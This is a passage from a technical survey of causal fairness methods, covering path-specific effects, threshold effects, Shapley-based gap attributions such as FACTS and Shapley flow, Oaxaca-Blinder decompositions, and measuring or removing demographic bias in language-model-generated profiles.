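the threshold is 0.5, and λ is the effect of sex on the mediator. They state that the direct part is α in the score and α/β in the decisions, while the indirect part is λβ in the score and λ in the decisions. Since β is below 1, the threshold would always enlarge both.

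This result does not follow for the mediator they describe. Suppose α=0.05, β=0.5 and λ=0.1, so that 50% of women and 60% of men have a PhD. Women then score 0.10 without a PhD and 0.60 with one, and men score 0.15 and 0.65. The company hires exactly the applicants with a PhD. The gap is 0.10 instead of the stated 0.20, and all of it is indirect because the threshold has removed the score's direct effect.

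The result does follow if the mediator is a continuous measure of qualifications, M = U + λA, with U spread evenly between 0 and 1. The example's limits on β suggest that a continuous mediator was intended, because they keep the score from exceeding 1 for mediator values up to 1 + λ, which a binary variable never reaches. The binary mediator appears in both Plecko and Bareinboim's May 2024 preprint and the published conference paper. The last term of the published formula also has the wrong sign. With the continuous mediator, the company hires women whose M is at least 0.8 and men whose M is at least 0.7.

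| | Average score | Share hired | Average R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women as they are | 0.35 | 0.20 | −0.15 |
| Women, if the classifier received A=1 | 0.40 | 0.30 | −0.10 |
| Women, if the mediator had also responded to A=1 | 0.45 | 0.40 | −0.05 |

There is no confounder, so the last row also describes the men. The threshold doubles both the direct and indirect parts, from 0.05 each in the score to 0.10 each in the decisions.

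They double because women's scores are spread evenly over a range of 0.5, from 0.1 to 0.6, so raising every score by 0.05 moves a tenth of the women above the threshold. The effect of a small rise in scores depends on how many people are just below the threshold. Every woman was just below it in the first hiring example, but the direct effect vanished in the PhD example because nobody was. An auditor who finds a small direct effect in a score can't tell whether it matters for decisions without looking at the scores near the threshold.

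### Imperfect scores and separate thresholds

Because few real scores are optimal, Plecko and Bareinboim divide each path's contribution into three pieces in an appendix to their published paper: the part in the recorded outcome, the difference between the actual score and the optimal one, and the effect of the threshold.

Suppose the company drops sex from its model and predicts hiring from the continuous mediator M alone. If men and women apply in equal numbers, the best such score crosses 0.5 when M reaches 0.75. The company then hires 25% of women and 35% of men.

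| Path | In the recorded outcome | From the imperfect score | From the threshold | In the decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 0.05 | −0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| Indirect | 0.05 | 0.005 | 0.045 | 0.10 |

Dropping sex as an input removes the direct part of the gap, which falls from 0.20 to 0.10. It also slightly strengthens the indirect effect in the score. Only men have the very highest values of the mediator M and only women have the very lowest, so M partly acts as a proxy for sex.

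A company might instead keep the original score and set a separate threshold for each group. If it lowers the women's threshold to 0.40 and leaves the men's at 0.50, it hires 40% of each group, and the gap is zero. But only 30% of the women would pass if the company treated them as men, so the direct part of the gap is now −0.10, which cancels an indirect part of +0.10.

Plecko and Bareinboim conclude that group-specific thresholds change only the direct part of the gap. This is true when only group 0's threshold changes, as it does here, but not in general. Suppose everyone in group 0 scores 0.4 and everyone in group 1 scores 0.6, solely because of their mediators. With a common threshold of 0.5, the gap is 100 percentage points, all indirect. Raising group 1's threshold to 0.7 removes the indirect part and closes the gap, while the direct part stays at zero.

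### Race in recorded reoffending and in the COMPAS score

Plecko and Bareinboim use the method to compare the effects of race along each path on the vendor's COMPAS score and on reoffending within two years, as recorded in Broward County. The direct effect was statistically distinguishable from zero for the score but not for recorded reoffending. The indirect effect was smaller for the score than for recorded reoffending, and the spurious effects did not differ significantly. Turning the score into a yes-or-no label at 50% had a pronounced effect along all three paths.

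If race has no direct effect on the recorded outcome, it would have none on an optimal score either. The vendor would then have added the direct effect in its score, since predicting well did not require it. The method is meant to provide this kind of evidence, which is more specific than a gap in scores.

It has two weaknesses. First, an effect that is not significant may still exist, so the records do not prove that there was nothing to inherit. Second, the data contain only a few facts about each defendant. If the vendor's score uses other facts that differ by race, their influence will show up as a direct effect of race, as could have happened with the mortgage software.

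Plecko and Bareinboim also estimated how much each defendant contributes to the direct effect and found that a small minority accounts for most of it. One would expect this from a threshold, because a small change in score changes the label only for people close to the line. In census data, they found that being male directly raised the chance of earning more than $50,000 and that applying a threshold of one half to the score enlarged this effect. They propose that regulators who permit a causal path should also say whether a threshold may enlarge the effect along it.

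### Language models replace more than the outcome

An ordinary classifier supplies only the rule for the outcome and takes a person's other attributes as given. A language model that writes a profile of an applicant may also generate the applicant's education, income, and even age and sex. It can therefore change the relationship between group and outcome at several points along a path.

Plečko (2026), in *Causal Bias Detection in Generative Artificial Intelligence*, measures these changes by replacing real-world mechanisms with a language model's own, one at a time. Every rate in the decomposition has the form

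Σ P(y | a, m, z) × P(m | a′, z) × P(z | a″),

where the sum runs over m and z, and a, a′ and a″ are the values of the attribute along the direct, indirect and back-door paths. Each factor can come from survey data or from the language model. The procedure replaces the first factor, then the second, then the third along with the mix of groups, and recomputes the direct, indirect and spurious effects each time. The three changes add up to the difference between the effect in the world and the effect in fully generated profiles. With an ordinary classifier only the first change can be nonzero.

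To get the language model's version of a mechanism, Plečko gives the model some facts about a survey respondent and asks for a short story that fills in others. For example, the given facts might be the person's race, sex and age, and the story might have to mention education, income and whether the person used marijuana in the past month. A second language model extracts the answers from the story. In a sample of 140 items, about 5% of the stories left the answer unclear, and the second model's answers matched a human reader's on 96.4% of the rest.

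The real-world data are samples of 8,192 people from each of three 2023 US surveys. The table's figures are in percentage points, with 95% intervals. A positive figure means the disadvantaged group (Black and Hispanic respondents in the first two surveys, women in the third) is more likely to have the outcome.

| Outcome | Direct | Indirect | Spurious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly marijuana use | −3.8 ± 1.8 | 0.2 ± 0.7 | 1.8 ± 1.0 |
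| Diabetes | 5.7 ± 2.0 | 2.7 ± 1.3 | −5.2 ± 1.3 |
| Income below $50,000 | 10.4 ± 1.9 | 0.3 ± 1.3 | 0.5 ± 2.7 |

Plečko ran ten open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma, DeepSeek, Ministral and Phi families and compared 27 effects per model with their real-world counterparts. Across the models, 15% to 44% of the effects were larger than in reality, 30% to 59% were smaller, and 7% to 44% had the opposite sign. Models from the same family were no more alike in these respects than models from different families.

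These percentages probably overstate how often the models depart meaningfully from reality. Three of the nine real-world effects in the table can't be distinguished from zero, so a change of sign there may be due to chance. A one-point shift also counts the same as a ten-point shift. Two cases that Plečko follows step by step are more informative.

| Mechanisms taken from the language model | Gemma 3 27B: direct effect on marijuana use | Qwen 3.5 27B: indirect effect on diabetes |
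|---|---|---|
| None | −3.8 ± 1.8 | 2.7 ± 1.3 |
| Outcome | −1.8 ± 2.7 | 3.2 ± 1.3 |
| Outcome and mediators | 4.3 ± 2.9 | −0.1 ± 1.8 |
| All | −1.0 ± 8.3 | −6.3 ± 1.5 |

In the survey, Black and Hispanic respondents were less likely to use marijuana than White respondents of the same sex, age, education and income. This difference reverses in Gemma's stories when the model supplies education and income as well as marijuana use. The size of a direct effect can depend on the mediators, as in the running example. Here the direct effect is an average over people with different education and income, and the model has changed that mix, which can change the average.

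Plečko reads the result as a stereotype in the model, and the reversal at that stage is statistically significant. In the last row, where the model invents people from scratch, the interval runs from about −9 to +7, which is too wide to show whether the reversal persists. The evidence of a stereotype is therefore limited to stories about people whose race, sex and age come from the survey.

The Qwen result is firmer. When the model supplied only the diabetes diagnosis, the indirect effect stayed close to its real value, so an audit that treated the model as an ordinary classifier would have found little wrong with this path. The effect disappeared when the model also supplied education, income, body mass index and exercise, and it reversed when the model supplied everything. With the three paths combined, Black and Hispanic respondents were about 3 points more likely than White respondents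 to have diabetes in the survey and about 10 points less likely in the generated profiles.

Thresholds probably play little part in these changes. The models drew their stories at random, much as a company might hire each applicant with the probability given by its score, so most of the change must come from the probabilities themselves. The figure for each step can also depend on the order of the steps. Plečko replaced the outcome first because the real records can then supply every earlier variable. Starting with the mediators would have required estimating real-world outcomes for combinations of traits that the language model had generated.

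The method requires a causal graph for each new subject, and it doesn't cover requests that infer a cause from its effect, such as asking for a person's sex given their salary. Plečko left out closed models because of the cost, so the figures do not cover the leading commercial systems.

### Removing chosen effects from generated text

*Causally Fair Generation with Large Language Models*, from October 2026, presents a method for removing these effects rather than measuring them. The method fits a statistical model to survey data, alters the data to remove the effects a user objects to, and draws a complete record from the result. The language model then writes a story around that record instead of choosing the facts itself. If the user removes every effect of group membership, records for women of a given age follow the same distribution as records for men of that age.

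The method also handles requests to infer a cause from its effects. An ordinary language model asked to predict an applicant's sex from their age, education and salary can rely on a stereotype about what men and women earn. After full removal, the answer depends only on age and any other confounders in the prompt.

The experiments used the same three surveys, an artificial population whose true effects are known, and four open-weight models. When the prompt only asked for a story, the gaps in final outcomes before any effects were removed differed from their reference values by an average of 4 to 10 points, depending on the model. When the records were drawn from the survey model, the average difference was 0.5 to 0.7 points. The next table shows the average size of the gap and its parts, in percentage points, before and after removing all three effects.

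| | Earlier attributes: before | Earlier attributes: after | Final outcomes: before | Final outcomes: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap | 8.65 | 0.64 | 6.56 | 0.54 |
| Direct | 5.59 | 0.69 | 6.82 | 0.40 |
| Indirect | 3.33 | 0.40 | 2.62 | 0.20 |
| Spurious | 0.76 | 0.09 | 2.98 | 0.07 |

The model generates the earlier attributes, such as income or obesity, before the final outcome, and they can pass an effect on to it. The remaining gaps are small, and all three parts are small too, so large effects are not cancelling each other out.

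A user can also exempt a path from removal. In the artificial population, the gap in low salaries between women and men was 9.3 points. Removing everything except the effects that pass through education left a gap of about 4 points. The indirect effect barely changed when the method targeted it, since most of it ran through education, which was exempt.

These results reflect the altered survey data more than the language models. The stories matched their source records in at least about 99% of cases, so nearly all the reduction happened before the language model wrote anything. The measurements also cover only the attributes in the record, so they would not detect stories that give a woman and a man the same job and salary but describe them in stereotyped ways.

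## Contributions as shares: dividing the gap among paths with Shapley values

Path-specific effects can miss a gap completely. Suppose a lender approves only applicants who have both savings and a steady job. Everyone in group 1 has both, and nobody in group 0 has either, so the gap in approval rates is 100 percentage points. Giving group 0 only savings or only steady jobs would change no decisions, so the effect along each path is zero. An analyst can recover the gap by switching one path after the other, but then whichever path comes second gets all 100 points, even though nothing in the lender's rule justifies treating the two paths differently.

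Allocation methods divide the whole gap among all the paths that produced it, back-door as well as causal. The shares must add up to the gap, and two paths that play the same role get equal shares. These methods are most useful when someone wants to explain a gap rather than find the effect of a particular change. In the running example, the two natural effects cover 31 of the 40 points and leave the other 9 unexplained. Causal effects would explain even less of a lender's gap if it came mostly from an age difference between the groups.

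The usual sharing rule is the Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for dividing a team's earnings among its players. Let v(T) be what a set of players T earns without the others. The players join one at a time, and each gets the amount by which v rises when they join. The Shapley value is a player's average amount over all possible orders. With two players, player 1 gets

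½ [v({1}) − v(∅)] + ½ [v({1, 2}) − v({2})].

In the lending example, each path adds nothing when it joins first and 100 points when it joins second, so each gets the average, 50. Shapley proved that no other rule meets four conditions: the shares add up to the total, interchangeable players get equal shares, a player that never changes anything gets nothing, and the shares from two games add when the games are added. The proof takes v as given, but for a gap in predictions, the analyst has to decide what the players are and what it means for one to be absent.

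### Sharing a gap among input features

The simplest choice is to make the model's inputs the players. *Explaining quantitative measures of fairness*, a tutorial by the computer scientist Scott Lundberg for the widely used explanation tool SHAP, first divides each person's score among the inputs. Here v(T) is the average score when the inputs in T keep that person's values and the others take values from people drawn at random. The analyst then subtracts each input's average share in one group from its average share in the other. Each person's shares add up to the difference between her score and the average score, so the group differences add up to the gap in average scores.

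Lundberg tested this on 10,000 simulated loan applicants whose true risk of default did not depend on sex. When the simulation understated women's incomes by random amounts of up to 30,000, the model rated women as riskier, and the method assigned the gap to reported income. In another run, two errors in the data cancelled out and left no measurable gap, but the shares revealed both. The tutorial also notes that the method would assign the gap to reported income if women really did earn less, so the shares cannot distinguish a recording error from a real difference.

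In *Explainability for fair machine learning*, Begley, Schwedes and colleagues (2020) tried to hide a model's bias from this kind of analysis. They trained a neural network on census data to predict high income and found a gap of 0.193 between men and women. They then retrained it with a penalty for using sex. The share of the gap attributed to sex fell to zero, but the gap itself fell only to 0.184, and the two models agreed on more than 98% of people. The shares attributed to marital status and "relationship", a person's role in the household, grew.

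Begley and colleagues count it as a strength that the shares sum to the gap, because a developer can move the shares around but cannot reduce their sum without reducing the gap. Because the shares can move, two models with nearly identical decisions can have quite different explanations. *Beyond Demographic Parity* (2023) shows that a zero share for the sensitive attribute does not generally imply a zero gap. It proves that the implication holds for a linear model with independent features and gives a counterexample with dependent ones.

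More recent work keeps features as the players. *FairSHAP* (2025) uses Shapley values to choose which data points to alter to reduce a gap. Amri-Jouidel, Kemel and Mussard (2026), in *Shapley meets Rawls*, add significance tests and compare five sharing rules. Their example uses census data, where the true positive rate (the share of actual high earners whom the model labels as high earners) was about 24 percentage points higher for men than for women. The table converts two of their five splits into percentage points. The "equal surplus" rule assigns each feature the amount it would contribute alone and divides the remainder equally.

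| Feature | Shapley value | Equal surplus |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 21.5 | 40.9 |
| Weekly hours | 14.1 | 10.9 |
| Years of education | 3.4 | −7.6 |
| Marital status | −14.8 | −20.1 |

Amri-Jouidel and colleagues count a feature as a source of unfairness if the difference between the groups is significant under at least three of the five rules. Age, hours and marital status pass. The vote is weaker than it looks because one of the five rules is the average of the two in the table. It also shows only whether a feature matters, not how much, and age accounts for less than the whole gap under one of those two rules and far more than the whole gap under the other.

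Feature shares also don't show how one feature acts through another. The earlier lender, which ignores group membership but uses savings and neighbourhood, has a gap of 0.22. Ordinary Shapley values assign 0.12 of this to savings and 0.10 to neighbourhood. But half of the savings share exists only because living in a wealthy neighbourhood makes it easier to save. Neighbourhood's full contribution, including what passes through savings, is 0.16.

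One response is to allow only orders in which causes join before their effects, which gives "asymmetric" Shapley values. This shifts credit to earlier causes, sometimes too much. Wang, Wiens and Lundberg (2020), in *Shapley Flow*, describe a model that predicts whether a pavement is slippery. The season affects rain and the use of a sprinkler, both of which wet the pavement, but only the sprinkler and the wetness directly affect the model's output. Ordinary Shapley values give the season no credit, while asymmetric values give it all the credit, even though turning off the sprinkler would change the prediction. A survey, *On Explaining Unfairness* (2024), presents dividing credit among paths as the answer to this problem.

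### How FACTS divides a gap among paths

Pan and colleagues call their method FACTS, for "Fairness-Aware Causal paTh decompoSition". It first lists every active path from A to Ŷ by starting at A and extending each path one variable at a time. Every section of an active path is also active, so the search can drop a path as soon as it contains a collider.

The analyst often does not know which way some arrows point. FACTS keeps a path with undirected links if it would be active whichever way they pointed, or if at least one set of directions makes it active and fits the independences in the data. This can produce paths that contradict each other. Suppose A affects both income and savings, and an undirected link joins the two. FACTS then keeps both A → income → savings → Ŷ and A → savings → income → Ŷ, though at most one can be right. Trying every combination of directions takes too long, since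 ten undirected links have 1,024 combinations. FACTS instead merges income and savings into a single variable with two components and gives the merged path one share.

The next step is to fit an equation for each variable on the list:

Xᵢ = gᵢ(predecessors of Xᵢ, features unrelated to A, Eᵢ).

The predecessors are the variables that come just before Xᵢ on the paths from A. The error term Eᵢ represents whatever makes one person's Xᵢ differ from that of other people with the same predecessor values. The method assumes that the error terms are independent of one another and of the other terms in their equations. More than one choice of equation and error term can fit the same data.

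The players are now the paths, and v(T) is a person's prediction when only the paths in T carry her true group. Every other path carries a group drawn at random from the population, and v(T) averages over this draw. Her error terms stay fixed. When T contains every path, v(T) is her actual prediction, and when T is empty, her group has no influence on v(T).

As with path-specific effects, a variable may need two values at once. Here the second value comes from the randomly drawn group instead of a fixed baseline group.

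Finally, FACTS computes each path's Shapley value for each person, averages these within each group, and subtracts group 0's average from group 1's. The running example has two paths. Pan and colleagues leave A out of the model's inputs, so their own examples have no direct arrow, but the procedure handles one the same way. If half of all applicants belong to each group, the average values of v are as follows.

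| Paths that carry the true group | Group 1 | Group 0 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.520 | 0.520 | 0 |
| A → Ŷ | 0.630 | 0.365 | 0.265 |
| A → M → Ŷ | 0.565 | 0.430 | 0.135 |
| Both | 0.720 | 0.320 | 0.400 |

For instance, when only the direct path carries a group 1 applicant's true group, she has the savings of group 0 half the time and those of group 1 the other half, so her average approval rate is (0.54 + 0.72)/2 = 0.63. The direct path adds 0.265 if it joins first and 0.400 − 0.135 = 0.265 if it joins second, so its share is 0.265. The path through savings gets the remaining 0.135.

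With other group sizes, the two orders give different amounts, but their average stays the same. If 80% of applicants belonged to group 1, the direct path would add 0.292 when it comes first and 0.238 when it comes second, which averages 0.265. We can also get these figures by starting from the natural effects, 0.22 and 0.09, and adding to each path half of the additional 0.09 that arises only when both switch.

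### What a share means for a back-door path

FACTS can account for the whole gap because it also gives shares to back-door paths. In the earlier lender example with confounder Z, it returns the same four figures as Wright's rule, including 0.06 each for A – Z → Ŷ and A – Z → M → Ŷ. But to get them, it has to treat Z as an effect of A. It fits an equation that predicts Z from A, even though Z either causes A or only shares a cause with it.

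Pan and colleagues' results for the COMPAS data show how much can depend on this. They predicted whether defendants would avoid reoffending for two years, with White defendants as group 1, and found these six leading paths.

| Path | Contribution to the gap |
|---|---|
| Race – age → prediction | 0.109 |
| Race → prior crimes → prediction | 0.066 |
| Race → juvenile offences → prior crimes → prediction | 0.017 |
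| Race – age → juvenile offences → prior crimes → prediction | 0.005 |
| Race – age → juvenile offences → prediction | 0.005 |
| Race – age → prior crimes → prediction | −0.017 |

The largest share, 0.109, belongs to a path through age, and the link between race and age is undirected in the graph. To compute this share, the method gives a defendant the age that the fitted equation predicts for someone of another race with the same error term. Changing a person's race would not change their age, so the share is not an effect of race, and no intervention on race would remove it.

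The figure still measures how much the difference in age between White defendants and all others adds to the gap, much as the spurious part of the causal explanation formula does. The explanation formula keeps this part separate from the direct and indirect effects, whereas FACTS lists it alongside them, and the paper's results show the link as an arrow from race to age. This figure is the largest in the list, and a reader could mistake it for a causal effect.

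### Tests on synthetic and real data

Pan and colleagues compared FACTS with path-specific effects on synthetic data with ten features, using two models: a small neural network and XGBoost, which combines many decision trees. They measured error as the size of the mistakes relative to the size of the true contributions.

| | Path-specific effects | FACTS |
|---|---|---|
| Linear data, neural network | 0.09 ± 0.03 | 0.06 ± 0.02 |
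| Linear data, XGBoost | 0.07 ± 0.02 | 0.07 ± 0.01 |
| Nonlinear data, neural network | 0.14 ± 0.03 | 0.10 ± 0.03 |
| Nonlinear data, XGBoost | 0.20 ± 0.07 | 0.10 ± 0.07 |

The methods tie in one linear case, as expected when path contributions add. FACTS does best in the nonlinear case with XGBoost, where it halves the error. However, the figures are averages of five runs and vary a lot.

The bigger question is how to know the true contributions in a nonlinear model, where the rival definitions disagree. According to an appendix, the "ground-truths" came from imposing symmetric structure and parameters. Giving each interchangeable path an equal part of the gap is natural, but it assumes two of Shapley's conditions, that interchangeable players get equal shares and that the shares add up to the total. Path-specific effects also treat interchangeable paths equally, but they are not meant to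 add up to the total. In the example of savings and steady jobs, neither switch alone changes anything, so the path-specific effects are correctly zero, yet they would be scored as 100% error. The experiment therefore shows that FACTS estimates Shapley shares well, but not that Shapley shares are the right target.

A second test measured how far the sum of the contributions was above or below the actual gap. The table gives the difference as a percentage of the gap.

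| | Path-specific effects | FACTS |
|---|---|---|
| Census income, neural network | 23% | 7% |
| Census income, XGBoost | 29% | 10% |
| COMPAS, neural network | 59% | 6% |
| COMPAS, XGBoost | 66% | 15% |

This comparison also favours the method designed to add up. Yet FACTS leaves a remainder, even though Pan and colleagues prove that its shares sum exactly to the gap. Whatever order the paths join in, the shares add up to v with all the paths minus v with none, so the remainder is the difference between the groups when no path carries anyone's true group. The proof sets this difference to zero because only the error terms and the features unrelated to A are left, and it assumes that both are independent of A.

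On real data, using COMPAS and XGBoost, a difference equal to 15% of the gap remained after the method had supposedly cut every link to race. Either the fitted equations missed part of how the features depend on race, or the graph omitted a link. Sampling error may add to the remainder. The remainder at least makes the problem visible, whereas the estimated parts of the causal explanation formula always add up to the gap, even when the causal assumptions behind them are wrong. But the division among paths can be wrong even when the remainder is small.

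As an example, Pan and colleagues used a US nutrition survey of 14,704 people and a model that predicts 15-year survival. The largest contribution to the gap between White and non-White people is 0.0324, about half the total of the seven largest paths. It runs through a variable that combines a poverty index with eligibility for food programmes. Another 0.0031 runs from that variable through the sedimentation rate, a blood test for inflammation. A further 0.0060 runs through the sedimentation rate without passing through the poverty variable.

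The feature-level methods assign the 0.0031 differently. Asymmetric Shapley values give the poverty variable 0.0355, the sum of its two paths' contributions. Ordinary Shapley values give it 0.0318 and give the sedimentation rate more, 0.0099 instead of 0.0061. Only the path version shows that poverty acts partly through inflammation.

It shows this only if the graph is right. Wang and colleagues drew the graph from what they called their "limited understanding" of the subject and described it as an oversimplification. Merging variables also hides a useful distinction here. Pan and colleagues introduce their method with the case of COVID-19, in which economic status and food insecurity lie on different paths and call for different policies, but their own main example gives poverty and food-programme status a single combined figure.

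### Gaps among people with the same outcome

The same approach extends to other measures of fairness. Equal opportunity requires equal true positive rates, so the corresponding gap is

P(Ŷ=1 | Y=1, A=1) − P(Ŷ=1 | Y=1, A=0).

Looking only at people with Y=1 can open closed paths, because Y is a collider for any two of its causes. Suppose people repay a loan if they have savings, a steady job, or both. As in the running example, 70% of group 1 and 40% of group 0 have savings. Half of each group has a steady job, whatever their savings. A lender who approves everyone with a steady job approves 50% of each group, so there is no gap in approvals.

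Among those who repay, however, the lender approves 59% of group 1 and 71% of group 0. People in group 0 have savings less often, so those who repay are more likely to have done so because of a steady job. The gap of −13 points (after rounding) arises along the path A → savings → Y ← job → Ŷ, although savings have no effect on jobs and the lender does not consider savings.

FACTS handles this by including the paths that conditioning on Y opens and by fitting separate equations for people with Y=1 and people with Y=0. The shares again add up to the gap under the method's assumptions. But the equation for jobs now describes an association created by selecting people who repaid, so this path's share is not a causal effect of group membership. Such paths are likely whenever two features affect the outcome, which is nearly always the case.

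### Removing paths to build a fairer model

Pan and colleagues also use the shares to change a model. They divide its accuracy among the same paths by the same rule, where accuracy means the average probability the model gives to the correct label. They then look for the set of paths to keep that minimises

−(accuracy shares of the kept paths) + λ × |gap shares of the kept paths|.

A larger λ puts more weight on closing the gap. Their algorithm removes one path at a time, always the one whose removal gives the lowest value, and returns the best set it finds. The new prediction for each person is v of that set, so the person's true group affects it only along the kept paths. They also retrain the model slightly to suit the altered inputs.

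In the nutrition example, λ=0 keeps every path and λ=1 removes them all. Pan and colleagues report that two remain at λ=0.1, the main path through poverty and a path through blood cell counts. The second contributes almost nothing to accuracy, but its share of the gap is −0.0082, so it offsets part of the first path's share. They concede that it may seem odd to keep a path for this reason and call it a limitation of judging fairness by a single number. The reported choice also doesn't match their table, where the path through blood protein adds 0.0032 to accuracy and only 0.0077 to the gap, so the formula should have kept it too.

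Across a range of λ, path removal gave a better trade-off between accuracy and the gap than two established methods on the COMPAS and nutrition data, but not on the census data. There, a single path through marital status contributes 0.116 to the gap and 0.034 to accuracy, far more than any other path, so removing it sharply reduces both the gap and accuracy. Pan and colleagues claim that path removal still has an advantage in every case because a user can see which paths are gone, while the other methods return a model without this information.

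The method has the practical drawback of requiring each applicant's actual group. Without it, a lender cannot calculate her error term, which is needed to work out what savings she would have had with a randomly drawn group. A lender whose original model never used race would have to start collecting it and using it in every decision. Removing a back-door path is even stranger, since it means assessing a young defendant as if he were older because people of another race are older on average.

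### Shapley flow and later work

FACTS averages over every order in which the paths can join, so its shares depend on how detailed a causal graph the analyst draws. Suppose a lender's program reads an applicant's savings and neighbourhood, and computes a risk flag from the neighbourhood. It approves applicants who have savings and either a wealthy neighbourhood or a good flag. The flag is good exactly when the neighbourhood is wealthy, so it never changes a decision. Suppose also that everyone in group 1 has savings and a wealthy neighbourhood, and nobody in group 0 has either.

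If the graph contains only the two inputs, each path gets half of the gap. If the analyst adds the flag to the graph, neighbourhood has two paths, either of which is enough when combined with savings. The savings path now completes the requirement in four of the six possible orders, so its share rises to two thirds even though the lender's decisions have not changed.

Wang and colleagues avoid this by restricting the orders. Their method, Shapley flow, follows one arrow out of a variable through all the paths that continue from it before starting on the next arrow. In the example, the two neighbourhood paths must therefore join one right after the other, either before savings or after it. Savings completes the requirement in two of the four remaining orders, so its share is one half, the same as without the flag. They call this property "boundary consistency" and prove that Shapley flow is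 the only method that combines it with their versions of Shapley's other conditions.

Shapley flow assigns credit to arrows rather than features, and an arrow's credit is the sum over the paths that use it. The credit flowing into a variable equals the credit flowing out, so a user can read direct and indirect influence from one diagram. The method explains the difference between one prediction and a reference prediction, not a gap between groups. But because it is linear, averaging its explanations over people in group 1, with people in group 0 as the references, would give shares of the gap. It would still need a complete causal graph, and it has no rule for arrows of unknown direction.

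Singal, Michailidis and Ng (2021) proposed a rival method, the recursive Shapley value, in *Flow-based Attribution in Graphical Models*. It also follows changes from the starting variables through the graph, and it is also the only method that satisfies its own list of conditions. The two uniqueness proofs cannot settle how to share credit, because people can still disagree about which conditions to accept.

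Plečko and Bareinboim (2024), in *Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Offs*, apply the Shapley value to the three parts of the causal explanation formula: direct, indirect and spurious effects. They train a separate predictor for each of the eight combinations of effects that could be removed. Each predictor must have none of the removed effects, and its remaining effects must match those in the recorded outcome. How much the gap falls when an effect is removed depends on which effects were removed before it, so they average the fall over all six orders and prove that the result is a Shapley value. They divide the loss of accuracy among the effects in the same way.

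This version reports the spurious part of the gap separately and ties each share to a change a developer could make. But it no longer explains a single fixed classifier, because every step compares two different models. In 2018 US census data, with salary as the outcome and sex as the attribute, removing either the direct or the indirect effect reduced the gap substantially. Removing the indirect effect lowered accuracy the most, while removing the direct effect reduced the gap the most per unit of accuracy lost.

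## Contributions as reductions: how far the gap would fall if a mediator were equalised

Governments, schools and employers can change how much people earn, save and learn, but nobody can change an applicant's race. Many epidemiologists and sociologists therefore take group membership as given and ask how much of a gap would remain if both groups had the same distribution of a changeable factor such as income or schooling. The factor's contribution is the amount by which the gap would fall.

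This question makes sense even to people who deny that race is a cause, and it covers gaps that are not effects of group membership. In *Nonparametric Causal Decomposition of Group Disparities*, Yu and Elwert (2023) give the example of the gap in adult income between the children of rich and poor parents. People find this gap troubling whether it comes from the parents' income or from their education and race, but only the first part is an effect of parental income. The analyst also needs fewer causal assumptions, because they concern only the mediator and not the group.

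### Composition and rates

The oldest methods of this kind involve no causal claims. In 1955 the demographer Evelyn Kitagawa divided the difference between two populations' rates into a part that comes from their composition and a part that comes from different rates within the same category. For a lender whose model approves applicants at the rates f(a,m), the two parts are sums over the values of m:

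Composition: Σ [P(m | A=1) − P(m | A=0)] × ½ [f(1,m) + f(0,m)]

Rates: Σ [f(1,m) − f(0,m)] × ½ [P(m | A=1) + P(m | A=0)]

In the running example, composition accounts for 0.135 of the 0.40 gap and rates for 0.265, the same figures as the Shapley shares.

In 1973 the economists Ronald Oaxaca and Alan Blinder separately published a regression version for studying wages. The analyst fits a line α + βM in each group. If M̄ is a group's average of M, the gap is

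β₀(M̄₁ − M̄₀) + [(α₁ − α₀) + M̄₁(β₁ − β₀)].

Economists call the first term "explained" and the bracket "unexplained". The lines in the running example are 0.2 + 0.3M for group 0 and 0.3 + 0.6M for group 1. The explained part is 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 and the unexplained part is 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.31. Multiplying the difference in savings by group 1's coefficient instead of group 0's gives an explained part of 0.18 and an unexplained part of 0.22.

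Oaxaca and Sierminska (2025), in *Oaxaca-Blinder meets Kitagawa*, stress that the two methods coincide only in special circumstances. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026), which applies both methods to the labour market, describes one such circumstance, in which the regression has a separate indicator for every category that Kitagawa's method uses. The savings example meets this condition, so the methods differ there only in their weights.

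The choice of coefficients can change the sign of the explained part. In *Do covariates explain why these groups differ?*, Quintero, Shreekumar and colleagues (2026) studied deaths among intensive-care patients. Among those with a moderately raised heart rate, men's death rate was 3.5 percentage points higher than women's. The part explained by measurements taken at admission was 2.1 points with the women's coefficients and −0.7 with the men's. Neither the negative figure nor the gap itself was statistically distinguishable from zero, so this case is better evidence that the estimate is unstable than that its sign truly reverses.

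Better prediction did not solve the problem. At least one part changed sign in 27 of 139 patient subsets with linear regression, and in 76 with TabPFN, a large pretrained model. The change was significant at the 5% level in 2 subsets with linear regression and 19 with TabPFN. Extending the method to individual features of a nonlinear model brings a further risk, because common functional decompositions can misattribute differences in outcomes between populations (*Common Functional Decompositions Can Mis-attribute Differences in Outcomes Between Populations*, 2025).

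The words "explained" and "unexplained" have no causal meaning by themselves. As in the earlier repayment example, a regression that omits family wealth will attribute some of wealth's effect to savings. The explained part may include the effects of past discrimination that kept one group's savings low, and the unexplained part includes every relevant unrecorded difference.

Which term matters also depends on the question. *Causal attribution by the chain rule* (2026) points out that the biologist R. A. Fisher used the same algebra to study natural selection. He treated the first term, the change in gene frequencies, as the causal one. Economists often care more about the second term, because different coefficients for men and women may reflect hidden discrimination.

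### Making the groups alike in one factor

*Identifying and measuring economic discrimination*, from IZA World of Labor, lists the lack of a general causal interpretation as a drawback of these decompositions, since nobody can change a person's identity group. But a decomposition can have a causal interpretation for the factor even if it has none for the group. In *Rejoinder*, VanderWeele and Robinson (2014) say their original article on race in regressions aimed for such an interpretation, one that did not require imagining an intervention on race itself.

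Jackson and VanderWeele (2017), in *Decomposition analysis to identify intervention targets for reducing disparities*, developed the idea into a method. They imagine a lottery in which each member of the disadvantaged group receives a value of M drawn at random from the other group's distribution. Everything else about the person stays the same, except what M itself affects. With Z as a confounder of M and the outcome, the disadvantaged group's new rate is

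μ = Σ P(Y=1 | A=0, z, m) × P(m | A=1) × P(z | A=0).

Equalising the mediator reduces the gap by μ − P(Y=1 | A=0), leaving a gap of P(Y=1 | A=1) − μ. In the running example, μ is 0.41, the rate found earlier for Ŷ(0, M(1)). Giving group 0 the savings of group 1 would therefore reduce the gap from 0.40 to 0.31.

The main assumption is that, among members of group 0 with the same Z, no hidden cause affects both M and the outcome. The data must also include members of group 0 with each combination of Z and M that the lottery could produce. The analyst doesn't need to assume anything about what causes group membership or what else it is associated with.

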